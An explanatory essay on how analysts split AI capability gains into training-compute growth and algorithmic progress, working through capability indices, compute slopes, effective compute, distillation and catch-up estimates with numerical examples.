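# Separating compute growth from algorithmic progress in AI capability trends

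## Capability indices, training compute and effective compute

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computation and partly because developers find better ways to use it. Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements in architectures, data and training procedures that produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. This progress is hard to observe directly because developers change both the methods and the amount of computation for nearly every new model.

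Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how fast models have improved, subtracting the improvement that extra computation would have produced with unchanged methods, and crediting the remainder to algorithms. The split matters for forecasting because the two sources of improvement face different limits. Computation depends on chips, electricity and money, while methods depend on researchers and, increasingly, on AI systems that assist them. The calculation requires a measure of capability that remains valid across several years of models.

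### From benchmarks to an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. Any one benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the early OpenAI models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. At the upper end, Epoch AI, the research group where several of the paper's authors work, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

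Ho and colleagues get around this by fitting many benchmarks at once, with an equation close to the one that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

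A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of capability it can usefully measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 extra points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability, but it also saturates sooner.

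Two models that have no benchmark in common can still end up on the same scale. Take three models and two of the mathematics benchmarks in a dataset that Epoch AI published:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-70B (Meta, July 2023) | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high setting (OpenAI, August 2025) | no score | 91% |

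GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and OTIS, so it can link Llama 2-70B to GPT-5. Rearranging the equation gives the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), as α_b × (C_m − D_b). When two models take the same benchmark, subtracting one's log-odds from the other's cancels the difficulty D_b and leaves the capability gap multiplied by the slope α_b. GPT-4's log-odds exceed Llama 2-70B's by 1.6 on GSM8K, and GPT-5's exceed GPT-4's by 6.9 on OTIS. Dividing by slopes of 0.2 and 0.3 (round numbers that happen to suit these models) gives gaps of 8 and 23 points, which puts GPT-5 about 31 points above Llama 2-70B. Epoch AI's fit to the full dataset gave 33.

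The OTIS half of that chain depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 1%. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the gap would be more than two points smaller. A real fit needs many models tested on more than one benchmark, preferably with scores well away from 0% and 100%.

The slopes are also unknown in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise of the index with time or compute is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

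The equation assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They find it a usable approximation because, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explains an average of 81% of the variation. The errors follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the index somewhat arbitrarily, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

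### ECI and AECI

The equation does not determine the scale for capability and difficulty. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

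Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale that is easier to read. The equation is the same, but Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which yield a range of plausible values for each model. It then stretches and shifts the results so that the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points.

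The data have also grown, to 59 benchmarks and 264 models with scores, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero, corrects for benchmarks with known faulty questions, and takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. In the Epoch AI data for summer 2026, GPT-4 scores 126 (90% interval 121 to 130), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162 (159 to 166).

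According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between these numbers are meaningful, and even those change a little whenever new data enter the fit. Llama 2-70B scored 116.8 in the dataset behind the GSM8K example and scores 113.6 in the 2026 dataset. Epoch AI also holds that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that any existing measure has this property. He argues that benchmarks measure something related to capability, and that equal steps in the measurement may be quite unequal steps in capability. How much this objection matters depends on how the index is used, and it matters less here than it might seem, as the effective-compute example will show.

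Anthropic introduced its own version of Epoch AI's ECI, the AECI, in April 2026 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. It applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and evaluations connect the internal results to the public ones, and Anthropic warns that its scores are "not directly comparable to public ECI scores". Anthropic also treats different configurations of a model as separate models, while Epoch AI merges them.

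A statistical consultant who has worked with Epoch AI noted in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* that Anthropic's first AECI chart mistakenly used the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the anchor point at 130, instead of the June release of the same name. The two are about four points apart on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic later corrected the chart.

The choice of units doesn't affect the ratio of the yearly rise in capability scores to the effect of extra compute, as long as an analyst measures both on the same scale. Doubling every ECI score would double both quantities and leave their ratio unchanged. But if an analyst divides a rise in AECI points by a compute effect estimated in ECI points, the result depends on the units of each scale.

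### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and for that stage there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it processes. Each parameter requires about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards to calculate how to adjust it. The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active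 parameters count.

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure and the other compute figures in the examples below exclude post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

People count such large amounts of compute in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A better reason to use logarithms is that capability seems to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Meta trained each Llama 2 model on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the 7-billion-parameter version took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the 70-billion version took ten times as much. Their ECI scores are 98.4 and 113.6, a gain of about 15 points for one order of magnitude. If the relationship is linear in the logarithm, the next order of magnitude would add another 15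 points, and each doubling would add between 4 and 5, whatever the starting compute. The trend is noisy (the 34-billion version scores a point below the 13-billion version), but Ho and colleagues see the same roughly linear pattern across their data. They call the slope of this line the compute slope and express it per factor of e (about 2.72) because they use natural logarithms.

### Effective compute

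A model's effective compute is the training compute that a fixed, older method would need to match the model's score on a capability index. This puts gains from better methods and gains from larger training runs in the same units.

Suppose the older method is Meta's recipe for Llama 2. In April 2024, nine months after Llama 2, Microsoft released phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly less than the smallest Llama 2 model took. Phi-3-mini's ECI is 117, above the 114 of Llama 2-70B, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Judging by those scores, the Llama 2 recipe would have needed more compute than that to match phi-3-mini, so phi-3-mini's effective compute is at least 11 times its training compute.

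I would not lean on the exact number.

The 90% intervals of the two scores overlap widely. Microsoft also trained phi-3-mini partly on text generated by other language models, and the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP figure excludes the compute used to generate that text.

Matching phi-3-mini against Llama 2-70B requires only that the index rank the two correctly, so stretching or squeezing the scale anywhere would leave the factor of 11 unchanged. Lewis's objection matters when a new model scores higher than anything the older method produced. Claude Fable 5 scores 162, while even Llama 3.1-405B scores only 129. To express Fable 5 in terms of an old Llama recipe, an analyst has to extend the recipe's line far beyond its last data point, and the result then depends heavily on whether an index point near 160 is worth the same compute as one near 110.

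Growth in effective compute is growth in physical compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. If developers use 4 times as much compute as a year earlier, and new methods make each operation as useful as 3 were before, effective compute has grown 12-fold. The logarithms of these factors add. In base 10, compute contributes 0.60 and methods contribute 0.48, for a total of 1.08. The index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so index points add too. At 15 points per order of magnitude, compute contributes about 9 points and methods about 7. Any percentage of progress attributed to algorithms is therefore a share of the total logarithmic growth.

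In practice the analyst knows the total and the compute growth, and divides: 12 / 4 = 3. That quotient is the algorithmic residual.

### A residual with a precedent

Economists have used this method since the 1950s. In 1957 Robert Solow asked how much of the growth in American output per hour came from workers having more capital, such as machines and buildings. He took the growth of output per hour, subtracted the growth of capital per hour weighted by capital's share of national income, and attributed the remainder to technical change. Output per hour roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and capital explained only about an eighth of the increase. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder a year before Solow, called it a "measure of our ignorance". The remainder became known as the Solow residual, or total factor productivity.

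In the AI version, the index score replaces output, training compute replaces capital, and the compute slope replaces capital's weight. Solow could take capital's weight from the national accounts by assuming that competitive markets pay capital what it contributes. Market data don't provide the compute slope, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate it from a few families of models that share a training recipe. Their central result, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, is very sensitive to this estimate.

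Abramovitz's description also applies here. The residual includes everything the analyst failed to measure, so it reflects better training data and errors in measuring compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grew fourfold but the analyst believes it grew threefold, the residual is a third too high.

Earlier researchers did similar calculations with narrower measures of output. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching the accuracy the image classifier AlexNet reached on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019. Later work on language models used pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, which gives a longer record than most benchmarks do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model can compress text, independent of reinforcement learning,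 the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A loss-based estimate therefore misses any gains from that stage. A capability index includes those gains because it scores finished models, so the two approaches can give different rates of algorithmic progress even when both are calculated correctly.

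## The calculation, with numbers

Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability score to its training compute with one equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the index score, F is the training compute, and k is the compute slope, the number of index units gained when compute grows by a factor of e. The term b stands for the quality of the methods, including the training data. Of two models trained with the same compute, the one with the higher b has the higher score.

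On a chart with ln(F) on the horizontal axis, all models built with the same methods fall on one straight line. We assume that better methods raise the line without making it steeper, but this may well be wrong for some important methods.

Suppose that over one year the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor G, and the quality of their methods rises by Δb. Writing the equation for both years and subtracting gives the yearly rise in the index:

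ΔC = k × ln(G) + Δb

To find the total growth in effective compute, T, keep the first year's methods. Then Δb is zero and compute has to produce the whole rise, so ΔC = k × ln(T). Solving for T:

T = exp(ΔC / k)

Dividing by the compute growth that actually took place leaves the algorithmic residual:

R = T / G = exp(ΔC / k) / G

So the calculation needs three numbers: the yearly rise of the index, the compute slope and the physical compute growth.

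### From 0.55 index units to a factor of 5.3

Ho and colleagues fitted a line through the models that had the highest score at release, using data from 2023 onward. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65). Their average compute slope is 0.168. For physical compute growth, take 5× a year, a round figure for frontier models whose basis needs its own discussion. Then:

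T = exp(0.55 / 0.168) = exp(3.27) ≈ 26

R = 26.4 / 5 ≈ 5.3

With unchanged methods, developers would have needed about 26 times as much compute each year as the year before to keep the index rising at the observed rate. They used 5 times as much, which leaves a residual factor of 5.3 per year.

The same calculation is easier to picture in doublings of compute. At this slope, each doubling adds about 0.12 index units, so a rise of 0.55 is equivalent to 4.7 doublings. Growth of 5× accounts for 2.3 of them, which leaves 2.4 for better methods. In index units, compute contributes 0.27 and methods contribute 0.28. The split is almost exactly even here, but other inputs could give a different split.

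The uncertainty in the index trend alone makes a large difference to both the total and the residual. At the low end of the interval, 0.45 units a year, the total is 15× and the residual is 2.9×. At the high end, the total is 54× and the residual is nearly 11×. The choice of benchmarks accounts for some of this uncertainty. When Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks, 95% of the estimates of the yearly rise fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

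### The authors' own route

Ho and colleagues did not divide a total by an outside figure for compute growth. They worked from individual models, in three steps.

They first estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. Within such a family b should be constant, so any difference in score should come from compute. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a line to each family and averaged the three slopes, which gave 0.168.

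They then used k to compute b for each model as b = C − k × ln(F). For example, suppose two frontier models released a year apart score 1.8 and 2.3, and the newer one took four times as much compute. Compute accounts for 0.168 × ln(4) = 0.23 of the 0.5 gap, so b rose by 0.27.

Finally, they fitted a line to b over time for frontier models, leaving out those they knew to be distilled. The quality term rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k converts this into a compute factor:

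exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is the paper's central estimate. It means better methods alone would raise the index by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed. Ranking models by b instead of by their scores, and following the leaders on that measure, gives an estimate of about 9× a year.

The two routes are algebraically the same, because Δb equals ΔC − k × ln(G) and so exp(Δb / k) equals exp(ΔC / k) / G. The answers differ (5.3 and 6) because the data differ. The trend of 0.55 includes every model that set a new high score, with or without a compute estimate, while the trend in b can only include models that have one. If the index really rose by 0.55 units and b by 0.297, compute must have grown about 4.5× a year, not 5×.

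Dividing totals is easier to follow and lets an analyst see how changing one input affects the result, but it combines averages that may describe different sets of models. Working model by model pairs each score with that model's own compute, but it excludes frontier models whose developers disclosed too little. Neither method is clearly better, and the difference between their results is small compared with the uncertainty they share.

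### Where an error in the compute slope ends up

Most of that shared uncertainty comes from k. The next table compares the published results for each family with the simpler calculation. The last three columns are new calculations, not results from the paper, and use a rise of 0.55 units and compute growth of 5× for every row.

| Source of k | k | Published rise in b per year | Published residual (95% interval) | Total, exp(0.55 / k) | Total divided by 5 | Compute's share |
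| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 98× | 20× | 35% |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× (1 to 50 across families) | 26× | 5.3× | 49% |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 21× | 4× | 53% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 16× | 3× | 59% |

Analysts estimate physical compute growth from chips, training times and model sizes, without using k. An error in k therefore changes the total but not the fivefold compute growth, so the residual absorbs the whole error. If k is too low, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the analyst credits better methods with progress that came from compute.

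An error in k also produces a proportionally larger error in the residual, because k appears in an exponent. Lowering k by 10%, from 0.168 to 0.151, raises the residual from 5.3× to 7.6×, whereas a 10% error in compute growth would change it by only about 10%.

Compute's share of the logarithmic growth, k × ln(G) / ΔC, is proportional to k and varies much less than the residual. Between the lowest and highest slopes in the table, compute's share rises from 35% to 59%, while the residual changes more than sixfold. It is therefore safer to say that compute and methods each contributed somewhere near half than to say that methods improved 5.3-fold.

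Twelve models from one company don't give a very precise estimate of k. Llama 3.1 is the outlier, and Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of its slope, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Distillation could explain the low slope, because smaller models distilled from a larger one perform better than their own training compute would suggest. As far as the researchers know, though, Meta did not distill the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Excluding the family would raise the average slope to 0.19 and lower the residual in the simple calculation to 3.6×. Including distilled models adds Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which has a slope of 0.15, and hardly changes the average.

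The slope can also change when Epoch AI refits its index. In the 2026 data, the 15-point gap between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models gives a slope of 6.6 ECI points per factor of e in compute. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The total would then be exp(14 / 6.6), or about 8×, and the residual only 1.7×. The paper's own slope for Llama 2, converted to ECI points, would give a residual of nearly 4×. Two models are too few for a serious estimate, so this mainly shows how noisy a slope can be.

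Another concern is that the slope comes from Meta's open models, while the frontier trend comes largely from closed models built by OpenAI, Google and other developers. If their methods turn extra compute into capability at a different rate, the average over Meta's families is the wrong slope for the frontier, and measuring it more precisely with more Llama models would not correct it.

### Fitting compute and date together

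It might seem better to skip the families and let all the data determine both effects at once. A regression can do this with an equation like the following, where t is the release date in years and r is the yearly gain from better methods:

C = k × ln(F) + r × t + constant

Ho and colleagues also tried this. They found a yearly gain of 0.37 units (0.29 to 0.46) at fixed compute and a residual of about 20× a year (95% interval 7 to 40). Together, these results imply a compute slope of about 0.12, the same as that of the outlying Llama 3.1 family.

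The trouble is that compute and date rise together. If compute grew by exactly 5× every year, ln(F) would itself be a straight line in time, rising by 1.61 a year. The regression could then determine only the sum 1.61 × k + r. For a total rise of 0.55 units, all of these would fit equally well:

- k = 0.12 and r = 0.36, which gives a residual of 20×
- k = 0.168 and r = 0.28, which gives 5.3×
- k = 0.22 and r = 0.20, which gives 2.4×

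The regression relies on real models that depart from the compute trend. In effect, it compares models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. Such models usually come from different developers or have different purposes, so their methods also differ. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that pair is evidence that extra compute does not improve performance. Pairs like this lower the estimate of k and raise the residual.

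A bias in the opposite direction arises if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods. Their models then score higher for both reasons, and the regression attributes too much of the gap to compute. Errors in the compute estimates weaken the measured relation between compute and score, which lowers the estimated k. Because date is known precisely and is correlated with compute, the regression then attributes some of compute's effect to date.

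Ho and colleagues also fit one line through all models with compute estimates, ignoring recipe and release date, and got a slope of 0.22. By their own reasoning this is too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes the effects of both to compute. For models at the capability frontier, this slope leaves a residual of 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1 to 6.5), compared with 20× when date is included in the fit. The two 95% intervals do not overlap. Each reflects scatter in the data and assumes that the equation is right.

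The families avoid this problem by holding methods fixed by design, which is a good reason to prefer them despite their small number. Ho and colleagues treat the regression as a sanity check. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), lead author Anson Ho is more critical of a related statistical model from his earlier work. That model assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches keep producing estimates of that size. His best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2×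 to 50×.

### Are index units equal?

All of these calculations assume that an index unit corresponds to the same amount of compute everywhere on the scale. Lewis objects to treating the intervals as equal because of the S-shaped curve in the index equation. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. This equality follows from the choice of curve and not from the data.

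Another curve would give different intervals. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the rise from 50% to 73% counts for more than three times as much as the rise from 88% to 95%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve explained 86.4%, so there is no reason to prefer either based on fit.

Lewis considers the choice between such curves fairly minor, since it mostly affects the gaps between neighboring models rather than the broad trend. He is more concerned that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any stretching or squeezing of the scale that preserves this order is equally legitimate.

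This means k may not be constant in the compute calculation. On a scale with a squeezed upper half, a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer units at the top than at the bottom, so an analyst who measures k at the bottom and applies it at the top will get the wrong total.

The calculation comes close to doing that. The strongest model in the three families, Llama 3.1-405B, scores about the same as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has 1.81 units on the paper's scale. The frontier went from 1.60 with GPT-4 to 2.65 with GPT-5, so about four-fifths of that climb lies above every model used to estimate k. If the slope in that range were 0.12 instead of 0.168, the total would be 98× a year. Llama 3.1, the highest-scoring of the three families, does have the lowest slope, but three families are too few to tell whether the cause is a squeezed scale, noise, or a real decline in how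 much extra compute improves capability.

The best reply generalizes the phi-3-mini comparison, which did not need equal units of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) sets out a more general version of the equation:

Y = f(A × F)

Y is measured performance, F is training compute, and A is the factor by which better methods multiply F, so A × F is effective compute. The three researchers assume only that the function f is smooth. If performance also always rises with effective compute, two models with equal performance have equal effective compute, so relabeling Y's scale changes f but not A.

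Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts a model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the model's index score, so a yearly rise of 0.55 index units multiplies it by 7.6. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.62, or about 4.2, whatever its starting length. Capability measured in minutes therefore has no constant compute slope, because the same increase in compute adds far more minutes to a long horizon than to a short one. To multiply the horizon by 7.6, a developer with unchanged methods would need 7.6^(1/0.62) times the compute, which is again about 26.

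Lewis accepts much of this in a footnote, where he grants that effective compute allows meaningful ratios of algorithmic efficiency. He adds that a model with ten times the effective compute of another need not be ten times as capable. He is right, so the number 26 describes how much compute the old methods would have needed and doesn't measure how much better the models became.

The reply still does not justify the constant k, however. Converting the index to time horizons worked because the same relation between compute and score carried over to the new scale, but the conversion cannot show whether that relation continues above the strongest Llama model. Testing that would require a family of models with a shared recipe and scores near the frontier.

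One way around the problem is to avoid using the slope and instead look for newer models that match older ones with less compute. Ho and colleagues took models whose scores fell within 0.3 units of each other, found the first one released, and measured how quickly compute use fell among later models in the same range. The yearly reductions ran from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They also followed scores over time among models with similar training compute and found a median gain of 0.4 units a year, somewhat above the 0.3 from their main method.

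These medians make it less likely that the main estimate is an artifact of the scale, but they are too noisy to replace it. At the average slope, a range of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of six in compute, so models counted as equally capable can differ by as much as a typical year's progress in methods. Close release dates add to the noise. A fivefold improvement in the month between Grok 4 and GPT-5, extrapolated to a year, would be an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times. Some of the trend lines also pass through as few as three models, so a single unusually efficient release can determine the rate.

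## Choosing the models on which the trend is measured

Suppose the best model of one year scores 1.80 on the index. A year later, developers release two models. The larger used ten times as much training compute as the first model and scores 2.30. The smaller used a quarter as much and scores 1.85. How much did methods improve during that year?

At the average compute slope of 0.168, ten times the compute accounts for 0.39 of the larger model's gain of 0.50. The remaining 0.11 is a rise in b, the quality of the methods, and is worth about a doubling of compute. The smaller model's reduced compute budget should have lowered its score by 0.23, but its score rose by 0.05. Its b therefore rose by 0.28, which is worth 5.4 times the compute. Measuring only how much less compute it now takes to score 1.80 gives a third estimate, a factor of 4.

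All three figures are correct for the same year, and people call all of them algorithmic progress, but they measure different things. The factor of 2 measures how much methods improved among the most capable models, which is the figure needed to explain or forecast the best score. The factor of 5.4 measures how much the most efficient methods improved, whether or not anyone used them in a large training run. The factor of 4 measures catch-up progress, the rate at which an existing capability comes within reach of developers with less compute.

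### The most capable models and the most efficient ones

The capability frontier consists of the models that had the highest index score at release, and the efficiency frontier of those that had the highest b. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of about 6× a year is for the capability frontier. They found about 9× a year on the efficiency frontier, with a range of 3× to 40×.

Both estimates use the same compute slope, so the difference comes from b, which rose by about 0.30 units a year among the most capable models and about 0.37 among the most efficient. At any date, the highest b is at least as high as the b of the most capable model. If the highest b also rises faster, the methods used in the most capable models must be falling further behind the best available, with compute making up the difference. That is plausible, since it costs developers less to try new methods on small models.

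However, some of the gap may be an artifact of errors in the compute estimates. Because b equals C − k × ln(F), an analyst who underestimates a model's compute overestimates its b, so the models with record values of b will tend to be ones whose compute was underestimated. The problem grows with the number of models. Suppose that all models are equally efficient and that the compute estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. The best of 10 models will then appear about 5 times as efficient as it is, and the best of 100 about 16 times, so the record would rise about threefold as the number of models grew from 10 to 100, even without any progress. Errors in compute matter less for models on the capability frontier, because analysts select those models by score alone.

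Estimates based on records also look more precise than they are. With the slope from the first Llama family, the 95% interval is 2× to 10× on the capability frontier but 6× to 10× on the efficiency frontier. A series of records can only go up, so its points tend to lie close to a rising line, which narrows an interval based on the scatter around that line.

Using the slope of 0.22 from the fit to all models, instead of the average of the Llama families, lowers the estimates to 2.7× a year on the capability frontier and 3.5× on the efficiency frontier. With a higher slope, compute accounts for more of each model's gain, which reduces the yearly rise in b on the capability frontier from 0.30 to 0.21. Each remaining unit of b is also equivalent to less compute, which alone would lower the capability frontier estimate from 6× to about 4×. The slope of 0.22 is probably too high, so these estimates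 are probably too low.

The choice of benchmarks also affects which models count as the most capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On a version of the index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. An analyst tracking the capability frontier in software engineering would therefore exclude Astra and its training compute.

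### With and without distilled models

Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew to be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Putting these models back lowered the estimated progress slightly, from about 6× to about 5× a year, although one would expect it to rise, because a distilled model can score well with little training compute of its own.

Distilled models probably change the capability trend so little because they are mostly cheaper, weaker versions of a flagship and rarely set a capability record. The change is also tiny compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the yearly rise in b with distilled models included runs from 0.0 to 0.5 units. More surprisingly, distilled models hardly affect the efficiency frontier either. Including them raises the estimate there from 8× to 9× with the slope from the first Llama family, and leaves it at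 4× and 30× with the slopes from the other two.

This doesn't show that distillation is unimportant, because the sample that excludes known distilled models probably still contains several undisclosed ones. Developers often don't say whether they used distillation, and Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled its o3 model from GPT-4.5.

Whether to exclude distilled models depends on whether the trend is meant to measure progress at the capability frontier or catch-up progress. Anson Ho explains in his Epoch AI essay that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce the best model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer reach higher capabilities with the same 10^25 FLOP. That is a good reason to exclude distillation when measuring frontier progress. Excluding it makes little sense for catch-up progress, because developers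 who are trying to catch up can use existing models. Distillation can also save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute spent on BERT itself.

### How quickly old capabilities become cheaper

Ho and colleagues found catch-up rates from 2× to 400× a year at single capability levels, and these rates depend heavily on the exact level. Models scoring between 1.3 and 1.6 gave a rate of 300× a year, while models scoring between 1.4 and 1.7 gave 10×, even though the two ranges overlap by two-thirds.

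A catch-up estimate starts from the first model to reach a chosen threshold. If its developer used far more compute than necessary, later models will appear to make rapid progress just by avoiding the same waste. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticized earlier work of this kind because the results depend on the threshold. An easy threshold makes better algorithms look unimportant because early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute. With a hard threshold, better algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress because early models might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it. The estimated pace could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the threshold.

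The same dataset can support very different rates. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to estimate the separate effects of compute, release period and developer for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Between the first and last periods, the improvement shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is between 3× and 4× a year.

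They also looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% after correcting for guessing. Among ten major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold over roughly two years, or about 7× a year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90× a year. The shared rate averages over hundreds of models, whereas the 8,000-fold reduction depends on one early model that used a lot of training compute and one later model that used very little.

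Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency even between models from the same developer and period. A model at the 10th percentile would need 41 times as much compute to match the performance of one at the 90th. At 6× a year, that gap equals about two years of progress in methods. An analyst who happens to compare an inefficient older model with an efficient newer one could easily double or triple the measured rate.

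Their conclusion about the capability frontier has a similar weakness. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, based largely on comparing Llama 2-70B with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used almost 5,000 times as much training compute. But GPT-4 came out in the same early period as Llama 2-70B and scores about 12 points higher on the ECI, so the comparison doesn't start at the frontier. The factor of 5,000 is also hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-4.5 used about 110 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released only seven months earlier.

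### The case for 60× a year

Aaron Scher argued for a much faster rate of catch-up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. His main analysis used only models from 2023 to 2025 whose compute estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely".

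Scher set thresholds at every fifth point of the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he found the first model to reach it and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time and used its slope to calculate the yearly reduction in compute.

The reductions ranged from 2× a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000× at a score of 45, with a median of 16×. Scher got the headline figure of roughly 60× by averaging the logarithms with weights he chose himself, which gave 57×. He gave weight only to the nine thresholds up to 45. Leaving out the one at 45 would lower the average to about 25×.

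The line for that threshold starts with xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, according to estimates. Scher acknowledged that the field did not make a year's worth of algorithmic progress in that week.

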